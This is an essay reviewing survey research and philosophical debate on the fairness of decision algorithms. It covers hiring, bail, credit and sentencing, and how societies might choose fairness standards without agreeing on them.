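Lima and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one on hiring and one on bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike whatever their group, others about one that favoured historically marginalized groups, and others about one that favoured historically privileged groups. A comparison group was not told how the algorithm treated different groups.

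Liberals and conservatives both liked the algorithm that treated similar people alike, and participants generally gave low ratings to the one that favoured privileged groups. This agreement may be shallow, like the consensus among policy documents, because the description did not mention any conflict between equal treatment and other aims.

Participants disagreed about the algorithm that favoured marginalized groups, and the divisions between them varied with the setting. In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more, and race made no significant difference. In the bail experiment, white participants considered the algorithm less fair and supported it less than other participants did, and politics made no significant difference.

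The disagreement was partly about facts. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people as marginalized. In the bail study, white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. But reading beforehand that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to marginalized groups did not change some participants' ratings. The text did not specify the groups, so participants may have pictured different ones.

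Much less is known about differences between countries. Rasel and colleagues say that research on perceived fairness is largely Western, and they designed a bilingual questionnaire for Bangladeshi students about everyday systems such as ride-sharing and beauty filters. Researchers would have to ask the same questions in several countries to separate the effect of the country from that of the setting.

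### When a machine decides

People often find an assessment less acceptable when a machine makes it. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about assessments by employees and by automated systems in four settings. In hiring, 76% found the human assessment acceptable and 44% the automated one. The figures were 73% and 46% for mortgages, and 46% and 33% for prison sentences. For health insurance they were almost equal, at 49% and 48%.

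Participants valued people's ability to consider circumstances that data leave out, such as an immigrant's short credit history. They also worried about employees' prejudices and moods, and some expected a machine to be more objective. They rated ways of making a decision, so the study does not show how they would react to the same rejection from a person and from a machine. In the prison scenario, members of minority groups were less accepting of automation than others, but the difference was barely statistically significant and the researchers made several such comparisons.

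Bosri and colleagues then made participants choose between fairness and other aims. The table shows the share who put fairness first.

| Setting | Over accuracy | Over privacy | Over protection from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 20% | 63% | 40% |
| Mortgages | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| Health insurance | 22% | 46% | 45% |
| Hiring | 32% | 76% | 51% |

Privacy here means that an employee cannot find out whether the system's training data included a particular person. The insurance figure in that column is uncertain because the paper's own breakdown implies 39%. Each percentage comes from about 100 people, so the 51% for hiring is effectively an even split.

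The first column may overstate support for accuracy over fairness. The biased system in the fairness question favoured brunettes, and people might answer differently about race. Participants also tended to see unfair results as inaccurate, so some who chose accuracy may have thought they were choosing fairness too.

### Experts and the people affected

According to Luo and colleagues, experts who use the German credit data typically check for bias by age, gender and foreign-worker status. The 26 participants in their study chose six features on average. Fifteen included whether the applicant had a telephone, which one participant called "nonsense" as a basis for credit. Participants also tended to set stricter limits than the 80% ratio or ten-point gap that experts often use.

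This compares participants with published practice, not with experts doing the same task. The participants also didn't have to build a model that met all their demands, some of which may have been incompatible. Rasel and colleagues cite interviews with 18 specialists who struggled to define fairness and to reconcile it with business priorities.

Researchers disagree about justice even when they study the same system. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) describe six conceptions of justice and ask what would replace COMPAS under each one.

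| Conception | What a system for detention decisions might do |
|---|---|
| Capitalism | Put a price on release, as money bail does |
| Socialism | Assess needs, such as those of a child left without a parent |
| Fundamental rights | Help defendants challenge the grounds for detention, without predicting their behaviour |
| Utilitarianism | Weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release |
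| Communitarianism | Apply the community's own standards, perhaps through a sentencing circle |
| Social justice | Let the groups most affected decide what to measure and whether to use the system at all |

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka place COMPAS closest to utilitarianism because it estimates the harm of release. A critic who starts from fundamental rights would object to it even if its error rates were equal. The labels are debatable, since a defender of free markets could say that paying a court to get out of jail is not a voluntary exchange. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka also do not count how many people hold each view, so their warning that research on human-computer interaction favours social justice, and that people with other views may keep quiet, is plausible but untested.

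### May anyone impose an egalitarian standard?

Suppose a bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The gap disappears when an auditor compares applicants with similar income, assets, education and credit history, but discrimination elsewhere explains why minority applicants have less of these. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that regulators and campaigners should not accuse such an algorithm of bias if people can reasonably disagree that using it is wrong:

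1. In public life, calling an algorithm biased amounts to demanding that someone fix it, restrict its use or compensate its victims.
2. It is authoritarian to press a moral demand on people who could reasonably reject it.
3. The usual accounts of bias assume that inequality is bad in itself and that anyone who adds to an injustice acts wrongly.
4. People can reasonably reject both assumptions.
5. Nobody should therefore use those accounts to press demands in public.

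They count a disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist even if both sides had equally good evidence, reasoned flawlessly and had adequate moral motives. The restriction covers laws, official guidelines and activism, but not a philosophy class or a company's decision about its own software.

Zhang (2022) gives an egalitarian account in *Affirmative Algorithms*, understanding algorithmic fairness as relational equality, the ideal that people should stand as equals in society. Muralidharan and colleagues use the example of a test for a diabetic eye disease to show that one can reasonably reject egalitarianism. Human graders detect 90% of serious cases. An algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else, so all patients benefit, but unequally. An egalitarian sees something wrong with this, while someone who thinks justice means good enough care for everyone does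 not. If the algorithm detected only 89% in the first group, using it on them would be unjust under every major theory of justice, because they would get worse care than human graders gave them.

Their example against the other assumption is Taylor Swift. Her success is partly due to unjust social advantages, and her earnings widen inequality, but it is hard to believe she does wrong by selling albums.

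Muralidharan and colleagues would call an algorithm biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are failing in their responsibilities.

One objection is that libertarians permit so much that hardly any algorithm would count as biased. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that a libertarian can oppose laws against private discrimination and still think that discrimination is wrong. That libertarian could join others in condemning a lender that rejects Black applicants who pose the same risk as white applicants.

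A better objection is that the bank has power too. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) applies the same ideal of public reason to the decision-maker, who must justify a system by standards that all reasonable people could accept. A rejected applicant might reasonably reject the principle that a lender may hold the effects of past discrimination against her. If so, the bank is also acting on a disputed principle, and restricting her accusation leaves its policy in place. The bank could reply that it demands nothing of her and only declines to lend its money. A welfare office could not say this so easily, because people who need benefits cannot get them elsewhere.

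Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, argues against Binns that a society needs an audit of its implicit moral assumptions, not public reason as such. If almost everyone shares a prejudice, agreement will not expose it. Muralidharan and colleagues can reply that their test is what people would accept after flawless reasoning, not what they accept now. But nobody can observe the result of flawless reasoning, so someone has to guess which disagreements would survive it. Opinion surveys cannot settle which ones would, because some of the disagreement Lima and colleagues found was about who had been marginalized.

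The accuracy condition also seems too narrow. The Toronto-area school boards that assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically were not predicting anything, so under this condition their method could not count as biased, even though it disadvantaged Chinese-Canadian pupils.

### Deciding without agreement

Societies often act on concepts whose meaning is still disputed. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka point out that politicians who understand equality differently still debate, negotiate and vote until they have a working definition to put into law. Legislation gives citizens a say through their representatives and binds companies that do not want to comply. But Binns notes that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that a violation may stay hidden until someone makes the decision-maker explain the system. A new government can also reverse a policy, as happened with disparate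 impact in the United States.

Another option is to involve the people affected. In value-sensitive design, developers discuss the values at stake with those who use a system or are affected by its results, often hoping to reach a consensus. This can reveal concerns that experts miss, such as the telephone question in the credit data. Choosing who takes part is difficult because the mix of participants can change the outcome. If 70% of one group and 30% of another support a proposal, a panel with eight members from the first group and four from the second will have about seven supporters out of 12, while a panel with four from the first and eight from the second will have about five. Participants also need some power over the decision. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients, then went ahead with its pilot against the council's advice.

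A third option is for the decision-maker to choose a measure, record the reasons and let others challenge them. For Binns, accountability means that a bank must justify its system to a rejected applicant and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. The process would be a formality if the bank's own standards always prevailed, but if the applicant's always did, anyone could veto even an accurate and responsible system. Binns therefore wants both sides to appeal to shared principles. Under such principles, an applicant who used to benefit from a landlord's religious favouritism could not complain about losing that advantage, and a bank that could say only that a neural network had produced the result might automatically fail to justify it.

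This depends on people being able to see the reasons, which the draft European standard prEN 18283 does not ensure.

An employer could combine all three. A law might forbid separate thresholds for different groups but require employers to look for less discriminatory models. Employees and past applicants could help choose between equally accurate models with different gaps in selection rates. If the employer published its choice and its reasons, a rejected applicant from any group would know what to dispute, though she would still need a regulator or court that could make the employer reconsider.
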